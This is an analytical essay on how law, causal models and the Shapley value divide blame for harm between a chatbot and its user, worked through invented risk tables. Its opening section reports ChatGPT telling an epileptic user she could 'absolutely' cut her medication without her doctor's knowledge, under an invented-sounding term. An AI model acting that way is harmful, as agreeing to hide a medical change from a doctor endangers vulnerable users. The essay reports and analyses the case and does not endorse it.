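# Apportioning blame between a chatbot and its user when both contribute to a harm

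## The question and a worked example

Apportioning blame between a chatbot and its user means deciding how much of an injury each should answer for when both contributed to it. Courts have long divided losses this way between careless drivers, or between a manufacturer and a customer who misused its product. Chatbots raise the problem in a new form because people ask them about medicines, money and private troubles and then act on the replies. Injured users and bereaved families have sued the companies behind these systems, and the suits are pending. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinates several of them against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

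In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT helped her go from 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, to zero, and that this contributed to her death earlier that year. No court has tested the claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

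*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays some of the messages, citing the *New York Times*. By 2025 Wan was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, which she regarded "as a friend". Apparently while discussing an antidepressant, she asked whether the two of them could cut the pills themselves without telling the doctor. ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that", and assured her that some doctors tolerate "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the newspaper that they had never heard of the term.

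Suppose that every message is genuine and that the taper did lead to the death. Wan raised the idea of leaving her doctor out, at least in that exchange, and she decided whether to take the tablets. ChatGPT approved and gave her plan a respectable-sounding name. People who ask how much of the outcome was the chatbot's fault may be asking for quite different things.

### Cause, fault, blame and liability

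They may want to know whether the replies made the death more likely, and by how much. This is a factual question about causal contribution, and answering it doesn't assign blame. For example, a pharmacist who fills a valid prescription can contribute causally to an overdose without doing anything wrong.

Fault is conduct that falls short of the care a reasonable party would have taken. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the parents' claim that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a tapering schedule. Fault can exist without causation, as when a chatbot gives an unsafe reply that nobody reads. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) allow for this in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human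 reviewer. Suppose the AI keeps a case and gets it wrong, but the human would have got it wrong too, so flagging it would have changed nothing. They still hold the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible, because a responsible system ought to have considered asking the human.

Moral blame depends on more than how careful someone was. In one psychological account, the Path Model of Blame, it depends first on whether someone caused the harm and whether they meant to. If they did not mean to, it depends on whether they were obliged to prevent the harm and whether they were able to. Wan was ill, isolated and, from late 2025, out of work. An observer could accept that her choices contributed a great deal to what happened and still blame her very little for them.

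Liability, finally, is the legal duty to pay. It usually follows fault, but it can arise without any. An employer pays for an employee's negligence however carefully it hired and supervised, and under strict product liability a manufacturer pays for a defect without proof that it was negligent. Fault can also exist without liability. A user who is careless of her own safety owes nobody money for it, and her fault only reduces or eliminates her award.

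The literature uses its terms loosely. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "blame" and "fault" interchangeably for what a juror finds. This does little harm in a study of juries, but it does more in an argument about a chatbot, where someone can show that a reply raised the risk and then treat that as settling who should pay.

### Who answers for the model

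Under current American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate anyone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports on a suit over a student's overdose and includes the remark that ChatGPT, had it been a person, "would be behind bars today". The suit is against the OpenAI Foundation and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

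The company legally responsible for a model may be the one that trained it or the one that runs the app. Sometimes these are different companies, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nguyen and colleagues treat the division of responsibility between two such companies as mostly a matter of contract, since they can negotiate it before any harm occurs or settle it afterwards. An injured user has no part in those negotiations. "Developer" can therefore refer to whichever company trains or deploys the model and is legally responsible for it, and any blame assigned to the model legally falls on that company.

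Lawyers make that substitution in two main ways. If they treat the model like an employee, its whole share of responsibility passes to the company that deployed it. If they treat it like a product, the company may be liable for the defect. The European Union applies strict liability to AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, but no American state has enacted such a rule for AI.

Ordinary people do not reliably make the substitution. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two invented accidents involving generative AI. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the system, the person using it and the AI, and about 36% gave the AI some share. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

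Three participants began with the same split for one of the accidents: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was removed from the split, one of them gave its whole share to the company, which then had 55%. Another assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell and the victim's more than doubled. Of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least part of that blame to the victim or the user. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the rest raises every remaining share. The shift remained in 26 of 95 allocations after an adjustment for scaling.

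The user and the victim were different people in the experiment, but in a case like Wan's they are the same person, so blame shifted to either role would count against that person's claim.

Another experiment found a tendency in the opposite direction. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) preferred to assign causality and blame to a human rather than an AI, even when both had made the same decision. They also gave the developer a strong causal role, which significantly reduced what they attributed to the user. The two results are broadly compatible, because the share people assign to a user depends partly on which other parties they are considering. That is a reason to want a method that does not rely on impressions.

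### An invented case

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. A user asks a chatbot about stopping a prescribed drug. The reply is either sound (for example, it warns against stopping suddenly and urges a call to the doctor) or unsafe. The user then either checks with a doctor or acts alone. The table gives the risk of serious injury for each combination, along with the risk to the same user if there had been no chatbot. All the numbers are invented.

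| | User checks with a doctor | User acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reply | 1% | 6% |
| Unsafe reply | 2% | 20% |
| No chatbot | 1% | 10% |

In the case we want to apportion blame for, the chatbot gave an unsafe reply, the user acted without checking with a doctor, and she was injured. Her risk of injury was 20%. If she had checked with a doctor, it would have been only 2%, because the doctor would have caught the error. If the reply had been sound but she had ignored its advice to call the doctor, her risk would have been 6%. That is lower than the 10% risk for someone who acts alone with no chatbot, perhaps because a user who gets a sound reply at least tapers slowly.

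How much did the unsafe reply add? That depends on what one compares it with. The conduct used for comparison is the baseline, and every measure of contribution needs one, whether or not its author mentions it. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin put it into a formula. The blameworthiness of an action *a*, measured against a reference action *a′*, is

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)}

or, in words, the amount by which the action raised the probability of the harm, with zero as the floor. For a user who acts alone, an unsafe reply measured against a sound one scores 20 − 6 = 14 percentage points. Measured against no chatbot, the same reply scores 20 − 10 = 10. The floor matters as well. A sound reply lowers the lone user's risk by four points compared with no chatbot, and the formula records this as zero, so a developer earns no credit for users its product protected.

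A developer will tend to favour the comparison with no chatbot, which has some merit because it measures whether the product left this user worse off than she would have been without it. The paper's own application uses a baseline of this kind, in which a human makes every decision without AI. The paper also discounts the blame where the AI makes decisions cheaper, which would help a developer whose product is quick and inexpensive to consult.

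Such a baseline can excuse bad work. A surgeon who botches an operation is still open to criticism even if the patient would have fared worse untreated. If the right comparison is with a competent reply, somebody has to decide how good a reply must be to count as competent. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's position, in a separate case, that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. That bears on the standard but hardly settles it, since a company can owe users a warning even if its product falls short of a doctor's care. An earlier version of the same model is another possible baseline, and a convenient one for engineers, but comparing the two would not count any flaw they share.

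The user's conduct also needs a baseline. The obvious choice is checking with a doctor, which would have cut her risk from 20% to 2% after an unsafe reply. That may be the wrong baseline for someone who has no doctor or cannot pay for one.

### Why a conversation is harder than a car crash

Two cars collide at a junction. One driver was speeding and the other ran a red light. Neither influenced how the other drove, so an investigator can reconstruct the accident with the first car going slower and the second unchanged, and see whether they still collide.

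The contributions to a conversation are harder to separate, because each message depends on the ones before it. If one message had been different, we can't know which of the later ones would still have been written. If the messages in Wan's case came in the order Harrison Dupré gives, ChatGPT had already suggested that she could "start microdosing" before she asked about cutting the pills in secret. Her question then seems partly a result of that suggestion. But ChatGPT made the suggestion while she was using it to draft requests to her doctor for a lower dose, so the suggestion was partly a result of what she had asked for.

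The table doesn't show this, because it treats the user's conduct as given. In practice, an unsafe reply makes acting alone both more dangerous and more common. To separate the two effects, suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of users act alone after a sound reply and 60% do so after an unsafe one. The average risk is then 2.5% with sound replies (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6) and 12.8% with unsafe ones (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20), a difference of 10.3 points. If the unsafe reply hadn't changed behaviour and 30% had still acted alone, the average would have been 7.4% (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20). So 4.9 of the extra points come from worse information, and 5.4 come from people who would otherwise have called a doctor.

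The question is who is responsible for those 5.4 points. Each of these users made a choice, and a careful person might have chosen differently. But the example assumes that these users would also have chosen differently if the reply had been sound. An analyst who holds the user's conduct fixed attributes none of the 5.4 points to the developer, while one who lets it vary attributes all of them. The arithmetic doesn't determine which approach is right, and in a real case nobody knows the 30% and 60% figures to begin with.

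The user also influences the chatbot. A user who says that her doctor has already agreed, or who rephrases a question until she gets the answer she wants, makes an unsafe reply more likely. At 1,500 messages a week, it is also not obvious what should count as "the reply", because the one that leads to harm may look harmless by itself and be dangerous only after months of encouragement.

Better records help up to a point. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, describes recent work that traces influence turn by turn through joint human-AI writing and similar tasks. That work suggests that the AI may have little effect on a person's overall direction and more on the smaller decisions along the way, which users do not always notice. If the same were true in the drug example, the wish to stop would be the user's own, while the schedule and the decision to tell nobody might owe more to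 the chatbot. This is a guess, since the work studied collaboration, not medical harm. Ye also argues that even a complete trace cannot establish who is responsible, because that depends on the obligations each side had in the setting.

### Three questions

The available methods address three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether a party contributed at all. Counterfactual tests address this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the party had acted differently. The second is how much the party contributed. The best-known way to divide a joint result into shares is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The third is who pays, which is addressed by tort doctrines.

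Human judgment may be weakest on the middle question. Nguyen and colleagues asked their mock jurors whether each party had caused the harm and whether it had had the obligation and the capacity to prevent it. When a juror's own answers put one party in a worse position than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. When the answers put two parties in the same position, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. The jurors could rank the parties fairly consistently, but their percentages were much less orderly. Small differences in those percentages can matter a great deal to the victim. Someone found 1% at fault for their own $100,000 loss recovers $99,000 under one American rule and nothing under another.

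## Counterfactual tests: would the harm have happened anyway?

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The invented user followed an unsafe reply about stopping her drug, told no doctor and had a seizure. If a safe reply would have prevented the seizure, the unsafe reply was a cause. If a doctor would have caught the error, her decision not to tell one was also a cause. Both can be true, so the test can show that the chatbot and the user each contributed, but not how much.

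### When the same advice was a search away

Suppose a web forum carried the same tapering schedule, and she would have found it within minutes if the chatbot had refused to answer. She would have had the seizure anyway, so by the but-for test the chatbot was not a cause. Or suppose she read both, and either alone would have convinced her. By the same test, neither the chatbot nor the forum was a cause, even though she got the schedule from nowhere else.

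The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, illustrate the problem with the counterfactual test using two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have been enough. Some lawyers try to save the test by describing the injury in more detail, for instance as destruction "by two fires" or as a death at a particular minute. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the answer, and that with enough detail anything becomes a cause, even the hat the victim was wearing.

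They prefer the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the result, and the rest of the set would not have been sufficient without it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the underlying idea in 1959, and Wright named the test in 1985. For the user who read both the chatbot's reply and the forum, one such set contains the reply, her trust in it, her dependence on the drug and the lack of any warning from a doctor. The other three conditions would not have produced the seizure without the reply. The forum is outside this set, so it doesn't stop the reply from being a cause, but the forum is also a cause because it belongs to a parallel set. If she never opened the forum, no complete set contains it, and the chatbot is the only source of advice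 that is a cause.

The test also works when many small contributions add up. If three people vote for a measure that needed two votes, each vote is a cause, because it would be enough when combined with just one of the others. Similarly, suppose 100 encouraging messages from a chatbot would have persuaded a user and she received 1,500. No single message was necessary or sufficient, but each belongs to some set of 100 that was just enough. Wright and Puppe disagree about cases in which one source was strong enough alone and another was only half as strong. Wright counts the weaker source as a cause, but Puppe does not. The same disagreement could arise over a friend's passing remark, made during months of encouragement from a chatbot.

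Often the complaint is that the chatbot left something out, such as a warning. In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, Wright treats an omission as a contribution when it makes a protective process fail. A missing warning meets this test if a warning would have sent the user to her doctor.

The weak point of NESS is the word "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) shows this with a case that Wright also discusses. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look like a sufficient set, which would make Claire a cause of the death. Wright answers that the set also needs Pamela to be alive when the poison takes effect. His answer is convincing because everyone knows roughly how poison kills, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what is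 sufficient to make a person stop taking her tablets. For decisions, Wright and Puppe therefore require only that the person considered the information and that it influenced the decision. A chat log may prove the first of these but will seldom prove the second.

The developer can still raise the web search under a separate limit on liability. Wright and Puppe recognise a "no worse off" limit, which can relieve a wrongdoer of liability for an injury it caused if the injury would almost certainly have occurred anyway through some other condition for which nobody is legally responsible. The developer would have to show that she almost certainly would have looked the information up, believed it and acted on it, not just that she could have looked it up. If she would otherwise have asked another company's equally careless chatbot, the limit as they state it seems not to apply.

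### From yes or no to degrees

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl replaced verbal descriptions of causes with equations. An analyst lists the relevant facts as variables, writes down how each depends on the others, and then changes one to see what follows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a version that handles cases with a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. But the analyst may hold any actual fact fixed while changing the suspected cause, including the fact that Billy did not throw. If neither Suzy nor Billy throws, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw was a cause.

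The same method works on the web search. The user never opened the forum. If we hold that fixed and remove the chatbot's reply, she has no schedule to follow. The result still depends on the equations, so two analysts with different models may disagree about the cause. Halpern regards this as a strength, because the argument is then about how the world works, which is what lawyers mostly argue about already.

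Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this yes-or-no notion into a number. They use an earlier version of the definition, which also lets the analyst change some of the other facts. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this factor. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have reversed the result, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must switch before one vote matters, and each supporter gets 1/6.

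For the user who read both the forum and the chatbot, either of which would have convinced her, *k* is 1 and each source gets 1/2. These scores add up to 1 only by coincidence. Each score measures how close a factor came to being decisive, and the formula doesn't require the scores to sum to 1. If the seizure required both an unsafe reply and a user who acted alone, each factor gets 1, for a total of 2.

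The degree of responsibility also depends on how the analyst divides up the chatbot's conduct. If all its encouragement is one variable, its responsibility for the outcome may be 1. If the encouragement is instead 1,500 separate messages, any 100 of which would have been enough, then 1,400 others must be removed before the outcome depends on a given message, so each message has a responsibility of 1/1,401. Treating the messages as a single variable makes more sense because one company answers for all of them, but that is the analyst's choice. Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests alternatives, such as weighting the variables or letting responsibility fall as 1/2^k, where k is the number of other variables that must change.

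*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of people counted triangles. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how much responsibility participants gave each group member better than either a simple counterfactual test or a rule based on how far off each person's count was.

Responsibility in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" to mean the average degree of responsibility across the situations an agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one. For example, if ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which rifle holds the only live round, the man with the live round has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

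A developer could make a similar calculation for an unsafe reply that is followed by an injury. Suppose the developer believes that in 60% of such cases the reply plays no part, in 30% it is decisive, and in 10% a forum also gives the user the same advice. Its blame is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.35. If an investigation later proves that the reply was decisive, the figure based on that later knowledge is 1.

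Chockler and Halpern point out that the beliefs used to assess blame need not be the agent's own. A doctor who has never heard that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame, given his own beliefs, when such a patient dies. If the danger is well documented, a lawyer will argue that he should have checked and should have known, and his blame is high given what he should have known. The same would apply to a developer that never tested its model on questions about stopping medication, because otherwise the companies that investigated least would receive the least blame.

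### The cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add what the better course would have cost. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing and Tom died. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. Their formula takes δ, the risk that an action *a* added over an alternative *a′*, and scales it down:

blameworthiness = δ(a, a′) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

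Here *c* is the cost of each action, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less the costs matter.

The discount helps account for the possibility that the user in the invented case has no doctor to call. Set *N* at 100. Acting alone raised her risk by 18 percentage points compared with checking. If calling a doctor costs her 5 units of money and trouble, her score is 18 × 0.95 = 17.1. If she is uninsured and the cost is 60, her score falls to 18 × 0.4 = 7.2. The unsafe reply raised the risk by 14 points compared with a sound one. If a sound reply would have cost the developer 10 units, the developer's score is 14 × 0.9 = 12.6. Whether the user or the developer scores higher therefore depends on the user's income.

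These scores are comparable only if both parties' costs are measured on the same scale, and it is hard to say how much of a company's testing budget equals a day's lost wages. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective.

Their scores can also add up to too little. In their example, many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses. If each has good reason to believe that the others will overfish, he can expect his own restraint to change almost nothing, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. Together they could have prevented the collapse, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. AI companies could be in the same position. If every developer reasonably expects that a user it turns away will get the same bad advice from a competitor, each can argue that its own refusal would have made no difference.

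### The probability of necessity

The measures so far mostly look forward from an action to its likely results. After an injury the question runs the other way: given that this user received an unsafe reply and had a seizure, how likely is it that she would have been spared without the reply? Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. It is the but-for test with a probability in place of a yes or no. Under two assumptions, it equals the share of the risk that the factor added:

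(risk with the factor − risk without it) / risk with the factor

In the invented case, that gives:

- for the model, measured against a sound reply, (20 − 6) / 20 = 70%
- for the user, measured against a visit to the doctor, (20 − 2) / 20 = 90%

Together these come to 160%, so they can't be shares of the blame. Of 1,000 hypothetical users in her position, 200 have seizures. Sound replies would have prevented 140 of the seizures, and visits to the doctor would have prevented 180. Those numbers add up to 320, so at least 120 seizures are counted twice. Either party could have prevented them, so each party's figure includes them in full.

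One could easily scale the figures down to total 100%, which gives the model 44% and the user 56%. But this method has no principled basis, unlike the Shapley value.

The first assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that people with and without the factor otherwise face the same risks. This is doubtful for both figures. People who call their doctors are probably more cautious in other ways, and people who get unsafe replies may have pushed for them. The second assumption is that the factor never protects anyone. For the unsafe reply, this means that no user would be safe with it but come to harm without it.

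Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much confounding can matter. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not assigned it. The formula puts the probability of necessity at (16 − 14) / 16 = 12.5%, which favours the manufacturer. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who take the drug die, as do 28 of 1,000 who avoid it. Those 28 are 1.4% of all 2,000 people, and the trial shows that 1.4% of people would die without the drug. The people who avoid it therefore account for all the deaths that would occur if nobody took it. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability of necessity for the two who took it and died is 100%.

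Tian and Pearl's numbers are hypothetical, but the warning applies to chatbots. An experiment that randomly assigns sound and unsafe replies measures the average effect across participants, whereas the person who sues sought out the advice and came to harm. Tian and Pearl's formulas cover harms that either happen or don't. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends them to ordered outcomes, which would suit a scale from a mild reaction to a seizure to death.

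### Choosing the baseline

The calculation so far compares the unsafe reply with a sound one. Without a chatbot, the user's risk would have been 10%, and using that as the baseline lowers the model's figure from 70% to (20 − 10) / 20 = 50%. A civil claimant generally has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. On the same facts, she would therefore prove causation if the baseline is a sound reply, but not if it is no chatbot.

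Tian and Pearl note that courts have often expressed this threshold as a relative risk, requiring the factor to more than double the danger. Here the factor exactly doubles it. They also show that the rule is cautious, because the formula gives only a minimum if the factor sometimes protects people.

Some users who would have stopped abruptly with no chatbot may taper because of it and avoid a seizure, even if the reply was unsafe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users would have seizures with no chatbot, and 200 would have them after the unsafe reply. If the reply protects 30 of the original 100, the other 70 have seizures either way, so 130 of the 200 seizures would not have happened without the reply. The probability of necessity is then 65%, compared with 50% if the reply protected no one. A developer that proves its chatbot protected some users therefore also raises the probability that it caused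 this user's seizure.

Neither party should be free to pick whichever baseline suits it. Wright and Puppe offer a principled way to choose one by requiring that the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct, rather than the conduct as a whole, caused the injury. If the wrong was an unsafe reply, the baseline is the same chatbot giving a safe reply. If the alleged wrong was offering the product to a vulnerable group at all, the baseline is no chatbot. The claimant therefore has some influence over the baseline because she chooses which wrong to allege, but she must then prove that it was a wrong.

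The formal literature mostly agrees. To measure blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with every alternative the agent had and use the largest difference, so a developer that could have given a sound reply can't escape blame by arguing that the harm would have happened without its product. They use a single default action, typically doing nothing, only to measure praise. A company that defends an unsafe reply by comparing it with no chatbot is therefore using their baseline for praise to judge blame.

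*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assigns responsibility by comparing what each party did with the best it could have done. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Had they braked, one would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the other 60%. The car with the better chance of stopping gets a responsibility of 0.64 and the other 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both had braked, and is assigned to neither car. A similar rule would expect more of a well-resourced developer than of a user in crisis, because the standard depends on what each was able to do.

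### Who should have asked for help

In one of two cases, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin apply their framework to GPT-4 replacing one of two human graders of school essays. They compared the combined grades with the original human ones on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.478, and they report the shortfall from 1, 0.522, as the system's blameworthiness. This is a weak use of their formula because an agreement score is not a probability of harm, and treating the human grades as the truth counts every disagreement against the AI.

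In the other case, a system looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A weak image classifier stood in for the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor who reviewed the cases the AI was unsure about. The system's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 when the stand-in doctor handled every case. The researchers classed each error as avoidable if the stand-in doctor would have got the case right, and inevitable if not.

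| Kind of error | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | No | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | 73 |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | 83 |
| Inevitable | Yes | The human | 2 |

The but-for test attributes 73 of the 158 errors to the AI's failure to ask for help. Under their rule, the AI's side is responsible for 156. The additional 83 are cases where asking would have changed nothing, but they think the AI should have considered it anyway. Their rule is a defensible standard of conduct, but using it to award damages would make a developer pay for injuries that the AI's failure did not cause.

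A chatbot comes closest to flagging when it tells the user to see a doctor. But a flag in the X-ray system hands over the decision, whereas a chatbot can only give advice, which the user may ignore. The sorting also assigns each error entirely to one side, so it can't account for a seizure that either a better reply or a more careful user could have prevented.

### Following an effect along a conversation

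Qi, Schölkopf and Jin leave sequences of decisions, such as conversations, to future work. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to trace how the effect of a single step spreads.

The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In one run, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later fails. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

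To see how that effect came about, the researchers rerun the scenario. The patient still gets the ventilator at step 10, but from then on the AI and the clinician choose as they would have after the vasopressors. The probability of success is then about 37%. So 45.6% of the effect passes through the later decisions of the AI and the clinician, and 54.4% passes through the patient's condition. The effect in the invented drug case can be split in a similar but rougher way, between worse information and changed behaviour.

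The next step is to split between the two decision-makers the part of the effect that passes through their decisions. Measuring each one's effect separately does not work, because the separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, choosing actions that would very probably have changed the outcome. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. They use the Shapley value to assign shares that do add up.

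They suggest that such a split could help assign blame more precisely. We can expect a clinician to foresee how a treatment will affect a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to the treatment. If the clinician isn't responsible for the AI's later responses, the clinician's blame for step 10 falls from 100% to 73.5%. A developer might similarly argue that it could not have foreseen what a user would do after a bad reply. Its case would be weaker than the clinician's, because it can study many earlier conversations, while the clinician may never have worked with that version of the AI.

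As the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, less of the effect came through the clinician's later decisions, and with complete trust none did. A user who does whatever the chatbot suggests would likewise contribute nothing through her later choices. This seems right as a description of influence, but it doesn't settle whether she was careless to trust the chatbot that much.

The method needs a model of how each party would have behaved in conversations that never took place. Triantafyllou and colleagues have a simulator for this, but they still need assumptions about its random factors, and they admit that these assumptions often fail in practice. A developer can restart its model from any message in a log and sample new replies, but nobody can do this with the user. When someone's behaviour can only be estimated, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*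 (2021) proposes adjusting the method so that errors in the estimate do not lead to too much blame, a property it names after the jurist William Blackstone. If an analyst protected both the user and the developer in this way, nobody might be held responsible for some of the harm.

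## The Shapley value: splitting a harm between contributors

In the invented drug case, the probabilities of necessity for the unsafe reply and the user's decision added up to 160%, so they can't serve as shares. The Shapley value gives shares that add up to the whole. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains of people who earn more together than apart. Economists later used it to divide the cost of shared resources, and some researchers now use it to divide harm.

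### Computing the shares

To use the rule, an analyst must first assign a number to every combination of contributors. Game theorists call a combination S a coalition, even if its members planned nothing together, and write its value as v(S). Here v(S) is the extra risk of injury when the parties in S behave badly and everyone else behaves well.

If the reply is sound and the user checks with a doctor, her risk is 1%. Neither party's bad conduct produced that point of background risk, so the analyst subtracts it from every figure:

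- both behave well: 1 − 1 = 0
- only the reply is bad: 2 − 1 = 1
- only the user's conduct is bad: 6 − 1 = 5
- both are bad: 20 − 1 = 19

Now add the two kinds of bad conduct one at a time. If the unsafe reply goes in first, it adds 1 point and the user's decision adds the other 18. If the user's decision goes in first, it adds 5 and the unsafe reply adds 14. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

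- model: ½(1 + 14) = 7.5 points
- user: ½(5 + 18) = 11.5 points

These add up to 19, so the model's share is 39% and the user's is 61%. The orders are only a way to calculate the average and don't represent who wrote first in the conversation.

For any number of contributors *n*, the share of contributor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of its members. The right-hand bracket is what *i* adds by joining S. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. With two contributors, that fraction is always ½.

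The formula also works in cases where the but-for test fails, such as the two merging fires that could each have burned down the house alone. Whichever fire is counted first adds the whole loss and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each fire half. If a chatbot and a web forum gave a user the same schedule, and either alone would have convinced the user, each would also get half.

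Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the formula to three firms that poison a salmon pond. The fish die once the pond holds more than 75 units of chemicals. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each, so the fish die only if the large polluter and at least one small polluter both contribute. Under the but-for test, only the large polluter is a cause, because the fish would still have died if either one of the small polluters had poured in nothing. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the loss to the large polluter and a sixth to each small one.

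### Why these shares and no others

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. N is the set of all contributors, and *u* is a second harm.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole harm | Σ φᵢ = v(N) |
| Symmetry | Two contributors who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without *i* or *j*, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
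| Null player | A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 |
| Additivity | A contributor's share of two harms together is the sum of its shares of each | φᵢ(v + u) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(u) |

Ferey and Dehez think that the first three have an obvious meaning in law. Efficiency, for example, means that the wrongdoers pay the victim the full loss and no more. They find additivity the hardest to interpret, and explain it with polluters who destroy two fish farms, some harming one farm and some the other. Under an additive rule, each polluter pays the same total whether a court decides the two losses together or separately.

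With two contributors, it is easy to see how the axioms force the answer. The worked example breaks into three simpler harms:

- 1 point that an unsafe reply adds whatever the user does
- 5 points that acting alone adds whatever the reply
- 13 points that appear only when both happen

The user is a null player in the harm that depends only on the reply, so the model gets that whole point. The model is likewise a null player in the harm that depends only on the user, so the user gets all 5 of those points. Neither party can produce any of the remaining harm without the other, so symmetry gives them 6.5 points each. By additivity, we can sum these shares to get 7.5 for the model and 11.5 for the user.

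The proof that the Shapley value is unique is only as persuasive as its axioms, which came from a theory about dividing gains. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, make this point about databases, where researchers use the Shapley value to measure how much each stored fact contributes to a query's answer. Earlier researchers had converted "true" and "false" into 1 and 0 so that they could apply the formula. Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that, after this conversion, only two of the four axioms describe something clearly desirable and one makes no sense.

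Injuries raise a similar difficulty. If a seizure counts as 1 and no seizure as 0, two such harms can add up to 2, which isn't a possible value for either. Defining v(S) as an expected loss in money avoids this, because a court can add the cost of a seizure to the cost of a broken arm, but somebody then has to price every injury, including death.

### The interaction part

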